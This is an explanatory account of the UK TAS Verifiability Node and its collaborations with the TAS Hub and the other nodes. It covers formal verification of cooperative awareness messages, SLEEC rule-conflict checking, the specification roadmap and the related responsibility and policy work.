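# The UKRI TAS Verifiability Node's work with the TAS Hub, the other nodes and their successors

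## How the Verifiability Node was tied into the programme

The Verifiability Node was a British research consortium that studied how to check that autonomous systems behave as they should. An autonomous system is a system of software, machines and people that can act with little or no human supervision, such as a firefighting drone or a robot that helps a patient get dressed. The consortium was one of six nodes in the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme, and a central Hub coordinated them. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body, spent £33 million on the programme. Mohammad Reza Mousavi, a professor of software engineering, led the Verifiability Node, first from the University of Leicester and later from King's College London.

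### The programme and its six nodes

The TAS programme grew out of the Big Ideas initiative of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI. EPSRC ran the programme with money from UKRI's Strategic Priorities Fund. The Hub came first. The University of Southampton's launch announcement, *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020), put the Hub's share at £12 million and named Southampton's Sarvapali Ramchurn as leader, with King's College London and the University of Nottingham as partners. More than 60 outside organisations had joined by then, including the BBC, Thales and Unilever.

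The Hub was both a coordinator and a funder. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) lists its objectives as building a connected research community, investing in fundamental research across disciplines, and giving regulators, companies and the public one place to go. Of its £11.7 million, £4 million was for "pump-priming" projects, which are grants to get new work started. The TAS Hub (2021) also planned a set of "grand challenges" and wanted the nodes to help choose among the ideas for them.

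The nodes were more loosely tied to one another. Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes* summarises the original call, which offered up to £20.5 million for seven nodes, at about £3 million each over roughly 42 months. Each node would be a separate entity, but the funder expected it to collaborate with the Hub and the other nodes, though the summary does not specify how. In the end there were six nodes. For the seventh topic, responsibility, UKRI (2021) offered up to four smaller grants worth £3 million in total, on condition that the winners "work in strategic partnership with the Nodes and the Hub".

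UKRI announced the six nodes and their leaders later in 2020:

- Functionality: Shane Windsor, University of Bristol. The team studied systems that change how they function as their surroundings change. Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Multidisciplinary Bristol team receives £3m to investigate trustworthiness of future robots* (2020) notes the catch, which is that such systems can be more useful but are also less predictable.
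- Governance and Regulation: Subramanian Ramamoorthy, University of Edinburgh. Existing rules tend to assume that a person is in charge and can step in. The team worked on how to certify and regulate systems for which that is no longer true, as the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020) explains.
- Resilience: Radu Calinescu, University of York. Its subject was systems that can cope with unexpected situations while still respecting social, legal and ethical norms, according to the University of York's *£3M awarded to interdisciplinary project to improve socio-technical resilience and trustworthiness* (2020).
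- Security: Neeraj Suri, Lancaster University. With colleagues at Cranfield University, Suri's team looked at how to protect autonomous systems when both their surroundings and the threats to them keep changing. TAS-S (2021), the node's first annual report, describes the work.
- Trust: Helen Hastie, Heriot-Watt University. This node drew on robotics, cognitive science and psychology, with partners at Imperial College London and the University of Manchester, as reported in National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems*.
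- Verifiability: Mohammad Reza Mousavi, then at the University of Leicester.

### What the Verifiability Node set out to do

The Verifiability Node began work in November 2020. The University of Leicester's *Dr Genovefa Kefalidou*, the staff page of one of the investigators, lists the grant (EP/V026801) at £2,923,653. Aarhus University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability* gives its term as 42 months, which would run to the end of April 2024. The grant reference ended in /1 at first and in /2 by 2022, when Mousavi was at King's, which is consistent with the grant having moved too.

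The node's membership also changed. RoboStar's *£6M awarded to interdisciplinary projects on verification and resilience of autonomous systems* (2020), from a robotics software group centred on York, listed five universities at the start. Two years later, the node's overview article had eleven authors from six universities: King's, York, Manchester, Sheffield, Leeds and Durham.

*Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022) starts from what it takes to trust a machine. Trust in an ordinary machine is mostly a matter of reliability. When a machine makes its own decisions, people also need to know that those decisions are for their benefit, a property the paper calls "beneficiality". The paper gives the example of the robot in *The Terminator*, which everyone around it would prefer to be unreliable, given what it intends. Mousavi and colleagues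 wanted to verify both properties, and they thought that no single modelling language, tool or technique could do it.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a firefighting drone must be flying home or on the ground whenever its battery is below 20%. This rule is a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do that someone can check it against. In temporal logic, a logic for statements about time, the rule is □(*b* < 20 → *home* ∨ *landed*), where *b* is the battery level in per cent and the box means "at every moment". Suppose also that the software reads the battery level every ten seconds and sends the drone home if the reading is under 20%, and that spraying uses at most 5 percentage points in that time.

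Formal verification means using mathematics and software tools to show that a model or program satisfies its specification. One such tool, a model checker, works through every state that the model can reach, and here it would soon find a fault. If the battery reads 21%, the drone goes on spraying, and just before the next reading it is still over the fire with about 16% left. Moving the trigger to "under 25%" removes the fault. The drone now carries on only if the battery reads at least 25%, so in every possible run of the model, the battery cannot have dropped below 20% by the next reading.

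The result holds for the real drone only if the figure of 5 points is right. An old battery on a cold day might lose 8, and the proof doesn't cover that case. Runtime verification, which checks a system's behaviour against its specification while it runs or from its logs, would cover it. A small monitoring program on board could compare the battery level and the flight mode with the rule every second and raise an alarm at the first breach. The monitor needs no assumption about how fast the battery drains, but it covers only the flights that take place, and the drone has already broken the rule by the time the alarm is raised.

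The node wanted to connect these techniques with others, such as testing and simulation, in one framework. Specialists would keep describing their part of a system in their own notation, and the framework would link the parts, work out an overall verdict and translate it back into each specialist's terms. Mousavi and colleagues divided the work into eight packages. Three covered the foundations: models and concepts, the unifying framework, and ways to compose models. Three covered the layers of an autonomous system: software and physical control, components that learn, and the symbolic reasoning that handles intentions, policies and ethics. The last two covered the "reality gap", the difference between a model and the physical platforms and human users it represents.

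The long-term vision was a "verified autonomy store". A developer would submit a component, such as a navigation module, and the store would verify it before releasing it. Users would then get a package containing the software, models of the component and of the platforms and environments it suits, the properties it satisfies and the evidence for them. If the developer changed the component, the store would verify the update automatically. An unofficial copy of the TAS Verifiability Node's vision page describes the store as a UK repository similar to an app store, and gives a horizon of about ten years for the science it required. The grant covered three and a half years, so the store should not be read as something the node was due to deliver. The overview article describes the aim as research "to enable the possibility of having" one.

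### Links to the Hub and the other nodes

On the same vision page, the node said it planned to achieve its vision with the Hub and the other nodes. It could do this in several ways, some of which are stronger evidence of collaboration than others.

Two "strands" ran across all eight work packages. Strand 1 consisted of shared case studies on a firefighting drone, which the team meant to extend so that it could communicate and interact with others, and a robotic arm that helps people dress. As Mousavi and colleagues describe it, this strand mainly linked the node's own work packages, by giving people on different packages the same drone or arm to work on. Strand 2 was engagement with stakeholders in general, through events, policy papers and popular articles meant to build a community. Neither strand had another node as its stated partner, although a common case study is easy to share. The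 dressing robot already had a link to the Resilience Node. The article's picture of it comes from a 2017 paper by Greg Chance and colleagues, one of whom, Sanja Dogramadzi of Sheffield, was a member of that node by 2020.

The Verifiability Node's firmest link to the rest of the programme was Ana Cavalcanti, a computer scientist at York who belonged to both the Verifiability and the Resilience nodes from the start. RoboStar describes a distinct job in each. For Resilience, Cavalcanti worked on usable formal notations for resilience requirements. For Verifiability, Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock led York's work on notations that would let people verify many kinds of property with many proof and testing techniques, and Rob Hierons contributed to this work from Sheffield. The two jobs fit together closely, since verification tools need requirements in a formal notation as input. Membership also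 overlapped elsewhere in the programme. Neville Stanton, who studies how people interact with automation, took part in the Resilience Node and appears on the University of Southampton's list of Hub researchers.

King's College London was a partner in the Hub from 2020 and became the home of the Verifiability Node when Mousavi moved there, so the overlap was not part of the original design. *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*, the university's record of its £2.17 million share in the Hub, lists Luc Moreau as lead and ten co-investigators, but not Mousavi. Sharing a university makes it easier to meet, but it is not evidence of joint work, and some sharing was hard to avoid in a programme this size. King's and Nottingham were also partners in the Governance and Regulation Node, and Manchester had people in both the Trust and Verifiability Nodes.

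The Security Node had a three-person "Hub Liaison" team, made up of Luca Viganò and Jose Such of King's and Derek McAuley of Nottingham. All three came from Hub universities, and Viganò was one of the Hub's co-investigators at King's, so the node had direct contact with people inside the Hub. According to TAS-S, the team was meant to make sure that the node worked closely with the Hub. The same report lists the node's first-year activities with the rest of the programme, including a workshop towards a Hub white paper, a seminar that Suri gave for the Resilience Node, and a joint workshop with Resilience on surveillance. It doesn't credit any of these to the liaison team, so it is hard to tell how much the team achieved.

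The evidence for a similar post at the Verifiability Node is weaker. An unofficial copy of the node's home page lists Genovefa Kefalidou, a specialist in human-computer interaction at the University of Leicester, on the management board as "Engagement and Node Liaison Officer". Kefalidou's own staff page at the university confirms the roles of co-investigator and Engagement Officer but does not mention liaison. The longer title does not specify whether the liaison was with the Hub, with other nodes, or among the node's own sites. No first-hand evidence was found of a team like the Security Node's.

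### Where collaboration stood in 2022

The overview article includes a short passage on the node's partners inside the programme. It is a useful baseline because it separates what the team was already doing from what it hoped to do. Mousavi and colleagues had deposited the text by July 2022, 20 months into the node's 42 months, before it appeared in the magazine *Computer* in 2023.

The Verifiability Node was working with the Resilience Node on techniques for describing uncertainty in models of autonomous systems. If the drone's model assumes a fixed battery drain of 5 points, a proof based on it may not hold for an old battery. A model that states how uncertain the figure is would let the verifier say how far the result can be relied on. The team was also working with the Security Node, using threat analysis to decide where to focus verification. Checking everything about a complex system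 takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to begin with the parts an attacker would target.

The TAS-S report for 2020–21 independently supports the second of these. It describes joint work with the Verifiability Node on specifying and verifying how security properties combine when several autonomous systems operate together, and mentions a joint paper in preparation. The collaboration had therefore begun within the first year.

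On the rest of the programme, Mousavi and colleagues state only an aim to "expand our collaboration further". They do not name the Functionality, Governance and Regulation, or Trust nodes, and they mention the Hub only as the body that links the nodes.

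## Joint research with the Security and Resilience nodes

The collaboration with the Security Node led to a journal paper that uses threat analysis to decide what to verify. The stated topic of the collaboration with the Resilience Node was uncertainty, but the best-documented joint work is about rules that keep a robot's behaviour lawful and considerate.

### Verifying the messages between connected vehicles

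Connected vehicles broadcast short status messages called Cooperative Awareness Messages (CAMs) to each other. Each one gives the sender's position, speed and heading, so a car can slow down when the car in front does. The sender signs the message digitally but does not encrypt it, because every vehicle in range is supposed to read it. A false or missing message could cause a crash, so the security of these messages also affects safety.

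Normally one team looks for security threats and another verifies that the system behaves correctly. If either team changes the design, the other has to review it again. Farrell, Bradbury and colleagues (2023) combined the two jobs in *Security-minded verification of cooperative awareness messages*, using the threat analysis to determine which properties to verify.

Farrell and colleagues took one use of the messages, avoiding collisions, and asked who might abuse it and why. An attacker might want to cause a crash, clear traffic off a route, steer a car to a place where it is easier to steal, or pose as an emergency vehicle. They then sorted the threats with STRIDE, a standard checklist named for the initials of its six threat classes.

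| STRIDE class | What it means for a CAM | What the researchers did about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | An attacker poses as another vehicle | Model checking with SPIN |
| Tampering | An attacker alters another vehicle's message | Left to digital signatures |
| Repudiation | A vehicle denies having sent a message | Left to digital signatures |
| Information disclosure | A vehicle reads messages not meant for it | Nothing, since CAMs are for everyone |
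| Denial of service | Messages do not go out in reasonable time | Proof with Dafny, plus runtime monitors |
| Elevation of privilege | An attacker sends messages without permission | Left to certificates, which list permissions |

To choose between the classes, the researchers rated each threat's impact and likelihood as high, medium or low. They relied on judgement and published assessments because there is too little data on attacks against such new systems to calculate probabilities. They rated both spoofing and denial of service as high risks when the attacker wants to cause a crash. Information disclosure was also rated high in one case, where an attacker studies an emergency vehicle's messages to imitate it, but they left this class out because those messages are public by design.

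For spoofing, they used the model checker SPIN on a convoy of three vehicles. The leader picks a speed of 1, 3 or 5 units per time step and broadcasts it. The tail vehicle copies the leader's speed, and the middle vehicle takes the average of the speeds the other two report. At the start, the middle vehicle is 10 units behind the leader and the tail vehicle is 25 units behind. If *m* and *t* are their distances behind the leader, "no crash" means

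□(*m* > 0) ∧ □(*t* > *m*).

The middle vehicle always stays behind the leader, and the tail vehicle always stays behind the middle one. SPIN explored every run of the model and found no crash.

The researchers then added an attacker who can intercept a message to the middle vehicle from the leader, and one from the tail, and replace the speed in each with a false value of 1 or 5. This time SPIN found a crash. The leader's speed is 5, but the attacker tells the middle vehicle that it is 1. The middle vehicle slows down, and the tail vehicle, still matching the leader, runs into it.

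The researchers remedied this by giving each following vehicle a distance sensor. A vehicle now stops if the one in front is closer than 10 units, and speeds up to 5 if the gap is more than 25. The same attacker could no longer cause a crash. The result covers only one attacker and one small convoy, with distances the researchers had calibrated to suit it. They know of no systematic way to list every possible spoofing scenario.

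Denial of service called for a closer look at the algorithm that sends the messages. Farrell and colleagues wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that proves whether code meets stated conditions. The main condition concerns timing. If *tᵢ* is the time of the *i*-th message, then for every message after the first

*d* ≤ *tᵢ* − *tᵢ*₋₁ ≤ 1000 ms,

where *d* is a minimum gap of at least 100 ms. Messages that come too often can overload the network, and if they come too rarely, receivers may discard the last one as out of date. The proof still went through when the researchers dropped the assumption that sensor readings fall in a plausible range. An attacker who feeds the algorithm false readings can therefore make it send false messages, but cannot make it send them late.

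Whether a vehicle can keep up with the messages it *receives* depends on the traffic around it. Nobody can prove much about that traffic in advance, so a runtime monitor tracks the queue of unchecked messages. Checking one signature takes 14 ms on a typical on-board computer, or 8 ms with a lighter and less secure signature scheme, so a vehicle can check 71 or 125 messages per second. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the queue is longer than the vehicle can check in one second.

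The researchers ran it on logs from a simulated single-lane road, where every car sent ten messages per second. With two cars there were no alarms. With 50 cars, the queue was over the limit in about 95% of logged events under the slower scheme and 67% under the faster one. The first alarm came after 30 seconds under the slower scheme, when ten cars had joined the road, and after 48 seconds under the faster one, when 16 had.

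The simulation as described has no attacker. Ordinary traffic set off the monitor, so an alarm shows that a vehicle is overloaded but not whether an attack caused the overload. Overload is dangerous in either case because signatures normally stop spoofing, and a vehicle that cannot check them in time might act on a false message. The researchers also generated a monitor from the no-crash property but did not attach it to a running system.

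Farrell and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They relied on expert opinion alone to confirm that their SPIN, Dafny and monitor models of the same protocol agreed. They chose SPIN and Dafny because they knew them, and other tools might have suited the problem better. STRIDE also has no formal definition, so two analysts can classify the same threat differently. For example, the European standards body ETSI, which publishes the CAM specification, classed a vehicle's failure to send messages often enough as repudiation, since vehicles need not keep logs that would prove it, whereas Farrell and colleagues classed it as denial of service. According to a page about *Security-Minded Verification of Cooperative Awareness Messages* on Bradbury's website, the method does not cover threats that the analysts fail to think of.

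### What the TAS programme added to an older partnership

The team had started on this problem at least 14 months before the TAS nodes began work. In *Using threat analysis techniques to guide formal verification*, presented in Oslo in September 2019, Farrell, Bradbury and colleagues applied threat analysis, SPIN and Dafny to the same messages. They were then at the universities of Liverpool and Warwick, with support from the FAIR-SPACE Hub, an earlier UKRI-funded centre for robotics and AI in space. In 2020 several of them worked out the method in more detail for a satellite docking with another spacecraft.

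The TAS-S report for 2020–21 listed the later paper, on vehicle messages, as in preparation under its eventual title. None of the nine people named on the published paper is on the Security Node's team list in that report. The TAS-S report for 2021–22 no longer mentions the paper in its account of the same research strand, but it records that both nodes gave presentations at a regional computing event in July 2022. The paper came out online on 21 December 2023, as the record for Farrell and colleagues shows. It acknowledges grants from the Security Node, the Verifiability Node and FAIR-SPACE.

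All seven people who wrote the 2019 paper also worked on the later one, which has nine authors. By then they had moved. Four were at Manchester, a member of the Verifiability Node, and Bradbury was at Lancaster, which led the Security Node. These moves explain much of the link to the nodes. The seven's collaboration and its central idea, letting threat analysis guide verification, are both older than the programme. The later paper adds runtime monitors, a more detailed threat analysis, a convoy model that tracks distances, and a discussion of remedies. The two nodes helped to fund these improvements.

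### SLEEC rules and how they conflict

The work with the Resilience Node concerns requirements that engineers find hard to write down. For example, a firefighting drone should warn bystanders before filming them, but it should not sound a loud alarm right next to someone. SLEEC rules express such social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements in a form that software can check. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues designed the language for these rules with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, and describe it in full in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (2025).

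A rule has a trigger and a response, and it can also have a deadline and a fallback:

`when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds otherwise GoHome`

If the drone starts filming with a person nearby, it must sound its alarm within two seconds, and if it cannot, it must fly home. Rules can also have exceptions, which the language calls defeaters:

`when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35`

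Here the drone normally sounds the alarm when it starts filming. If a person is nearby, it flies home instead, to spare them the noise. But if the temperature is above 35 °C, there is probably a fire, and the rule doesn't restrict the drone, even if someone is nearby.

Each rule can be sensible by itself and still clash with another. Getir Yaman and colleagues give this pair:

- RuleA: `when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25 then GoHome within 1 minutes`
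- Rule3: `when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes`

RuleA brings the drone back when its battery is nearly empty and there is no sign of fire. Rule3 keeps a drone with a blaring alarm away from its operators, who may be at its home base. Suppose the battery becomes critical at 20 °C and the alarm goes off 13 seconds later.

| Time | Event | RuleA | Rule3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | Battery critical | Go home by 60 s | No restriction |
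| 13 s | Alarm sounds | 47 s left | Do not go home before 313 s |
| 60 s | None possible | Go home now | Do not go home for another 253 s |

To find such cases automatically, the software translates each rule into tock-CSP. This is a process algebra, a notation that describes a system as processes taking part in events, and its special event *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time, here one second. Once triggered, the two rules become

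RuleA: 60 ◀ (*GoHome* → *Skip*)

Rule3: *Wait*(300)

RuleA's process allows at most 60 tocks before *GoHome* happens, and then it ends. Rule3's process lets 300 tocks pass and allows nothing else. The model checker FDR runs the two side by side. Because both rules mention *GoHome*, it can occur only if both processes allow it. After 60 tocks, RuleA's process allows no more time to pass and Rule3's process does not allow *GoHome*. Nothing more can happen, so FDR reports a deadlock and the sequence of events that led to it.

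A drone that flew home in the first 13 seconds would have avoided this deadlock. But if the alarm sounds first and the battery becomes critical a minute later, Rule3 forbids the drone from flying home for four more minutes while RuleA allows only one, so it has to break one of the rules.

FDR also checks for a subtler kind of conflict, in which time can still pass but the rules together block every useful action. It checks for redundant rules too. For example, a rule that requires an alarm with no deadline adds nothing to one that requires the same alarm within two seconds, so the experts can delete the first rule.

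### Checking a design against the rules

The last step checks whether the robot's design follows the rules. An engineer draws the design as a state machine in RoboChart, a notation for robot software that York researchers had helped to develop before the nodes began. The tools translate the design, like the rules, into tock-CSP. A design conforms to a rule if, for every sequence of events that the design allows, the rule allows the relevant events in the same order and at the same times.

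Getir Yaman and colleagues found a rule violation in their own simple drone design. The drone starts filming at 36 °C, detects a person and sounds its alarm. One second later, the battery becomes critical and the drone flies home, which Rule3 forbids.

For a larger test, they asked five experts from fields including law, ethics and psychology to write rules for the drone and for a robot that helps a person dress. They encouraged the experts to imagine extra abilities for both machines, and added some rules of their own.

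| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules from experts | 13 | 14 |
| Rules added by the researchers | 4 | 7 |
| Conflicts found | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies found | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules that the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts agreed that every conflict and redundancy the tool reported was genuine. They and the researchers also checked the rules by hand for problems the tool had missed, but the paper does not give the results. Some of the problems the tool reported were fairly shallow. The dressing robot's conflicts, for example, arose because different experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's abilities.

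The dressing robot's design conflicted with a rule about when to call for support. If the robot abandons an attempt to dress someone, the rule gives the user two minutes to agree to another try before the robot calls. But the design set a one-minute deadline for support calls, meant for falls. If a fall and an abandoned attempt coincide, the design requires a call that the rule still forbids. An expert agreed that one minute was too strict. The method can catch faults like this, but the evidence for this last step is thin, since it comes from seven rules and two designs. Most of the other rules referred to abilities that the designs did not have.

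Speed is another limit. Checking all 21 of the dressing robot's rules for conflicts and redundancies took less than 40 minutes on a powerful server, and the researchers expect a typical robot to need tens of rules, not hundreds. But when they made every deadline eight times longer, the redundancy check did not finish within six hours. FDR has to step through each second, and the temperature and other readings can change at every step, so the number of cases grows rapidly. A coarser unit of time would help when all the deadlines are multiples of it.

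The software is publicly available. Its first version, SLEECVAL, checked only the rules themselves. *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic, and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, SLEEC-TK, which can also check RoboChart designs. By then, the researchers had run it on 199 rules in seven specifications. Users liked the language but wanted plainer explanations of why two rules conflict.

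### Which node paid, and what happened to uncertainty

The Resilience Node funded this work. In both papers, Getir Yaman and colleagues credit its grant for the project as a whole and name the Verifiability Node's grant only as one source of support for Ana Cavalcanti, who belonged to both nodes. Cavalcanti made a substantial contribution, covering the formal analysis, the software and supervision. The other link between the nodes was the drone and the dressing robot, which the Verifiability Node also used as case studies. Every author was at York, so the project involved much less coordination between institutions than the paper on vehicle messages.

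Not every tool with SLEEC in its name comes from the TAS programme. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a separate tool for analysing SLEEC rules, acknowledges Canadian funding. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) includes the same language and FDR checks in a wider process.

The SLEEC papers contain plans but no results on uncertainty, the topic the Verifiability Node had named in 2022. The language treats `personNearby` as either true or false, although a detection from a drone's camera may be only fairly certain. Getir Yaman and colleagues wanted to let experts specify different responses for different levels of certainty, but the 2025 paper still lists adding probabilities to the language as future work.

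## Programme-wide work: the specification roadmap, policy and the symposium series

The Verifiability Node had closer ties with the Security and Resilience nodes than with the Functionality, Trust, and Governance and Regulation nodes. Its main joint work with those three is the roadmap paper *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), which had contributors from all six nodes and the Hub. Elsewhere in the programme, the node's members took part one or two at a time.

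### The workshop and its ten challenges

The paper came out of a two-hour workshop that the Functionality Node hosted on 15 September 2021, during the programme's All Hands Meeting. In *Do you want to know more about our research into evolving functionality*, the node invited researchers and engineers to identify problems that could become collaborative projects.

The paper has 15 authors. Mousavi and Jan Oliver Ringert came from the Verifiability Node. In *Verifiability Talk 19* (2021), Ringert, a computer scientist, described taking part in the node's research. By the time of the paper, Ringert had moved to Bauhaus University Weimar. The five authors from Bristol, including the Functionality Node's leader, Shane Windsor, had funding from that node. Subramanian Ramamoorthy led the Governance and Regulation Node, Luke Moffat worked for the Security Node, and Luc Moreau was a deputy director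 of the Hub. Yiannis Demiris was at Imperial College London, a partner in the Trust Node. The other four were two people from the Open University and two psychologists from Lancaster. At least one of these four presumably represented the Resilience Node, since the Functionality Node's *How do you specify for an autonomous system to be trustworthy?* counts all six nodes among the contributors.

The workshop produced ten challenges. The speakers identified the first six, one for each node's subject.

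| | Challenge | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Specifying human behaviour so that people and machines can cooperate | Resilience |
| 2 | Specifying systems that adapt to the person they assist | Trust |
| 3 | Finding standards and assurance for systems whose functions change | Functionality |
| 4 | Specifying systems so that they are verifiable | Verifiability |
| 5 | Specifying security from a social perspective | Security |
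| 6 | Establishing the facts about the environment and the real intent behind a requirement | Governance and regulation |
| 7 | Building explainability into the specification | Shared by the whole programme |
| 8 | Changing specifications over a system's lifetime | Evolving |
| 9 | Dealing with incomplete specifications | Evolving |
| 10 | Specifying competing demands and the behaviour of others | Evolving |

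Several of the other nodes' challenges are partly about verification. For Functionality, aviation standards assume that engineers will settle the requirements, build the system and test it before it flies. No existing standard covers a drone that uses machine learning to fly itself in uncertain conditions, so the paper calls for certification that continues during operation. For Trust, one example is a mobility aid for a disabled child. The aid's model of its user goes out of date as the child's abilities develop. The Governance challenge includes systems whose only stated requirement is to match what people do, such as a program that reads medical scans as a radiologist would. Checking that a system meets this requirement may not show that it does what anyone wanted.

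### What makes a system verifiable

A system is verifiable if a person or a tool can check that it meets its requirements and specification. The fourth challenge is to specify and design a system so that this check is as easy and intuitive as possible. This is hard for autonomous systems because they adapt and learn, and because both they and their surroundings are complex and varied. Besides requirements for function, safety, security and performance, Abeywickrama and colleagues want to include requirements whose only purpose is to demonstrate that the system is trustworthy.

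As in the Verifiability Node's own plans for a unifying framework, experts would state requirements in terms natural to their field, and the framework would connect the notations so that people could analyse how the requirements affect each other. The specifications would also have to make clear how the system works and why it makes the decisions it does.

Suppose a nurse specifies, in terms of rooms and people, that a hospital's delivery robot must never block a ward door, and a control engineer describes the robot's braking with equations for speed and distance. If someone steps in front of the robot as it passes a ward, a tool would need to handle both descriptions to work out whether the robot will stop in the doorway.

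The paper also calls for combining checks before and during operation, like the proof and the monitor for the firefighting drone's battery. The right combination depends on how much the system adapts and how much harm it could do. Abeywickrama and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved for safety-critical systems whose requirements are vague or uncertain. They also want design principles that make verifiability a goal from the start.

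Much of this also appears in the node's own plans. The roadmap is therefore good evidence that the node presented its agenda to the rest of the programme, but weaker evidence that the other nodes influenced its work. The clearest follow-up came from within King's College London. *Trustworthiness by design* (Moreau and Mousavi, 2024) presented the roadmap's challenges on verifiability and explainability to a general audience, largely in their original wording.

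### An overtaking car and a moving wall

Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, one of the paper's examples, shows why writing the specification is difficult. Under the rule, a driver who is overtaking should return to the left-hand lane as soon as possible without cutting in. Moving back early satisfies the first requirement but risks breaking the second. A person can judge a sensible gap between the cars, but a program needs that gap specified as a number.

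The paper does not try to formalise the rule, but a simple version might look like this. Let *g* be the gap between the two cars once the faster one has passed, *G* the smallest gap that does not count as cutting in, and *δ* the longest acceptable delay:

□(*moveBack* → *g* ≥ *G*) ∧ □(*g* ≥ *G* → ◇≤*δ* *inLeftLane*)

The box again means "at every moment", and the diamond means "at some moment within the next *δ* seconds". The car must not start moving back until the gap is at least *G*, and once it is, the car must be in the left lane within *δ* seconds.

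Suppose the slower car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the faster one at 25. If *G* is the distance the slower car covers in one second, the gap has to reach 20 metres, which takes four seconds. If *G* is the distance it covers in two seconds, the gap takes eight seconds to open. Rule 163 gives neither figure, and the right one may depend on rain or on whether another slow car is just ahead. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that driving instructors spend much of their time on special cases like these, and that much of the driving test checks whether learners interpret the rules in the same way. How to do something similar for machines is an open question.

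The formula also depends on how the other driver behaves. If the slower car speeds up to 25 metres per second when the gap is only ten metres, the gap never reaches *G*. The overtaking car could then stay in the right-hand lane indefinitely without violating the formula. An engineer could assume that the other driver keeps to a steady speed, but any proof based on this would not hold if the driver changed speed. The paper makes the same point about the Highway Code's advice not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down.

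In the second example, the specification has too few assumptions. It comes from a 2018 paper by Shahar Maoz and Ringert, and concerns synthesis, in which software builds a controller automatically from a specification. The specification requires a warehouse robot never to hit a wall. The synthesiser looks for a controller that works however the surroundings behave:

∃ controller ∀ surroundings: □(*robot* ≠ *wall*)

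Here *robot* and *wall* are positions. Nothing in the specification rules out moving walls, so in the worst case a wall moves to wherever the robot is. No controller can prevent that, and the synthesiser reports that no implementation exists. The remedy is to demand success only if the walls keep still:

∃ controller ∀ surroundings: □(*wallsStill*) → □(*robot* ≠ *wall*)

Now the synthesiser can find a controller. (A robot that never moved would satisfy this formula too, so a useful specification also needs goals, such as delivering boxes.) A person would know without being told that walls stay put. It is hard to find every gap of this kind before it matters. Gaps also cause trouble when people check an existing system. In one case the paper cites, an incomplete specification of an infusion pump led to a false alarm, and the researchers had to make the specification "much more complex" to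 remove it.

Even a complete set of safety rules would not be enough to specify what a trustworthy machine should do. Abeywickrama and colleagues imagine an automated car in a market square where people are wandering across the road. The safest option is to wait until the way is clear, but that might take all day. Creeping forward would work better, but the specification would have to define how much risk or rudeness is acceptable.

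The paper sets an agenda and contains no new verification method, tool or experiment. It deliberately leaves formalisation until researchers better understand what trustworthiness requires. That was a reasonable choice for a group that included psychologists and a sociologist, but it postponed the work in which the Verifiability Node specialised.

### Other contacts with the nodes and the Hub

Beyond the roadmap, there is no sign of a joint paper, tool or project between the Verifiability Node and the Trust, Functionality, or Governance and Regulation Nodes.

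The TAS Governance Node's *Previous Seminars and events* lists speakers from Functionality, Trust, Security and the Hub, but nobody it identifies with Verifiability. The closest link is Colin O'Halloran of the software company D-RisQ, who spoke about verifying safety-critical aerospace software. The unofficial copy of the TAS Verifiability Node website lists him as one of that node's outside advisers. The Verifiability Node also ran its own seminar series, which had reached its 56th talk by about mid-2023.

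The Hub's podcast, *Living With AI*, gave the node some publicity. Ana Cavalcanti joined researchers from projects on talking cars and on drivers' trust after a software fault or cyberattack in the episode *Are You Talking to Your Autonomous Car?*, hosted by Sean Riley.

### Responsibility and regulation

Some of the node's Manchester members also worked on Computational Agent Responsibility, one of the projects on responsibility that UKRI funded in place of a seventh node. It brought together philosophers and computer scientists from Manchester and Leeds. According to the University of Leeds's *Computational Agent Responsibility*, the project ran from January 2022 to June 2024 and was worth £284,918. UKRI had offered £400,000 to £700,000 per award, so that figure is probably only Leeds's share.

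The team argued that labels such as "right" and "wrong" are too simple for machines that make high-level decisions. It wanted a concept of responsibility that was philosophically sound and that engineers could build into a system and verify, as the University of Manchester's *Computational Agent Responsibility* explains.

A hypothetical care robot instructed to remind a patient at nine o'clock to take a pill can comply even if the patient does not take it. If the robot is instead responsible for the patient taking the pill, it has to keep trying or hand the task to someone who accepts it. A model checker could then look for any run in which the patient has not taken the pill and nobody is responsible for making sure they do.

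The project was linked to the Verifiability Node mainly through people. Michael Fisher, one of the node's two deputy leaders, led a round-table discussion with Helen Beebee of Leeds at the project's workshop, *Formalising Responsibility*, in Manchester in September 2023. The website of Fisher's research group, the Autonomy and Verification Network, lists the project and the node as separate parts of the TAS programme. The project therefore drew on the node's expertise, but it was not a joint venture between the node and the Hub.

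The Hub's main policy document from 2023, *AI regulation*, had no visible input from the node. It responded to the government's request for views on its plans for regulating AI. Of its 14 named authors, four give their affiliation as the Functionality Node, four as Governance and Regulation, and one as Resilience. The other five are the Hub's director, Sarvapali Ramchurn, two more people from Southampton, one from King's and one from Bristol. Nobody is listed as a member of Verifiability, and the author from King's is a public policy specialist whose entry mentions no node.

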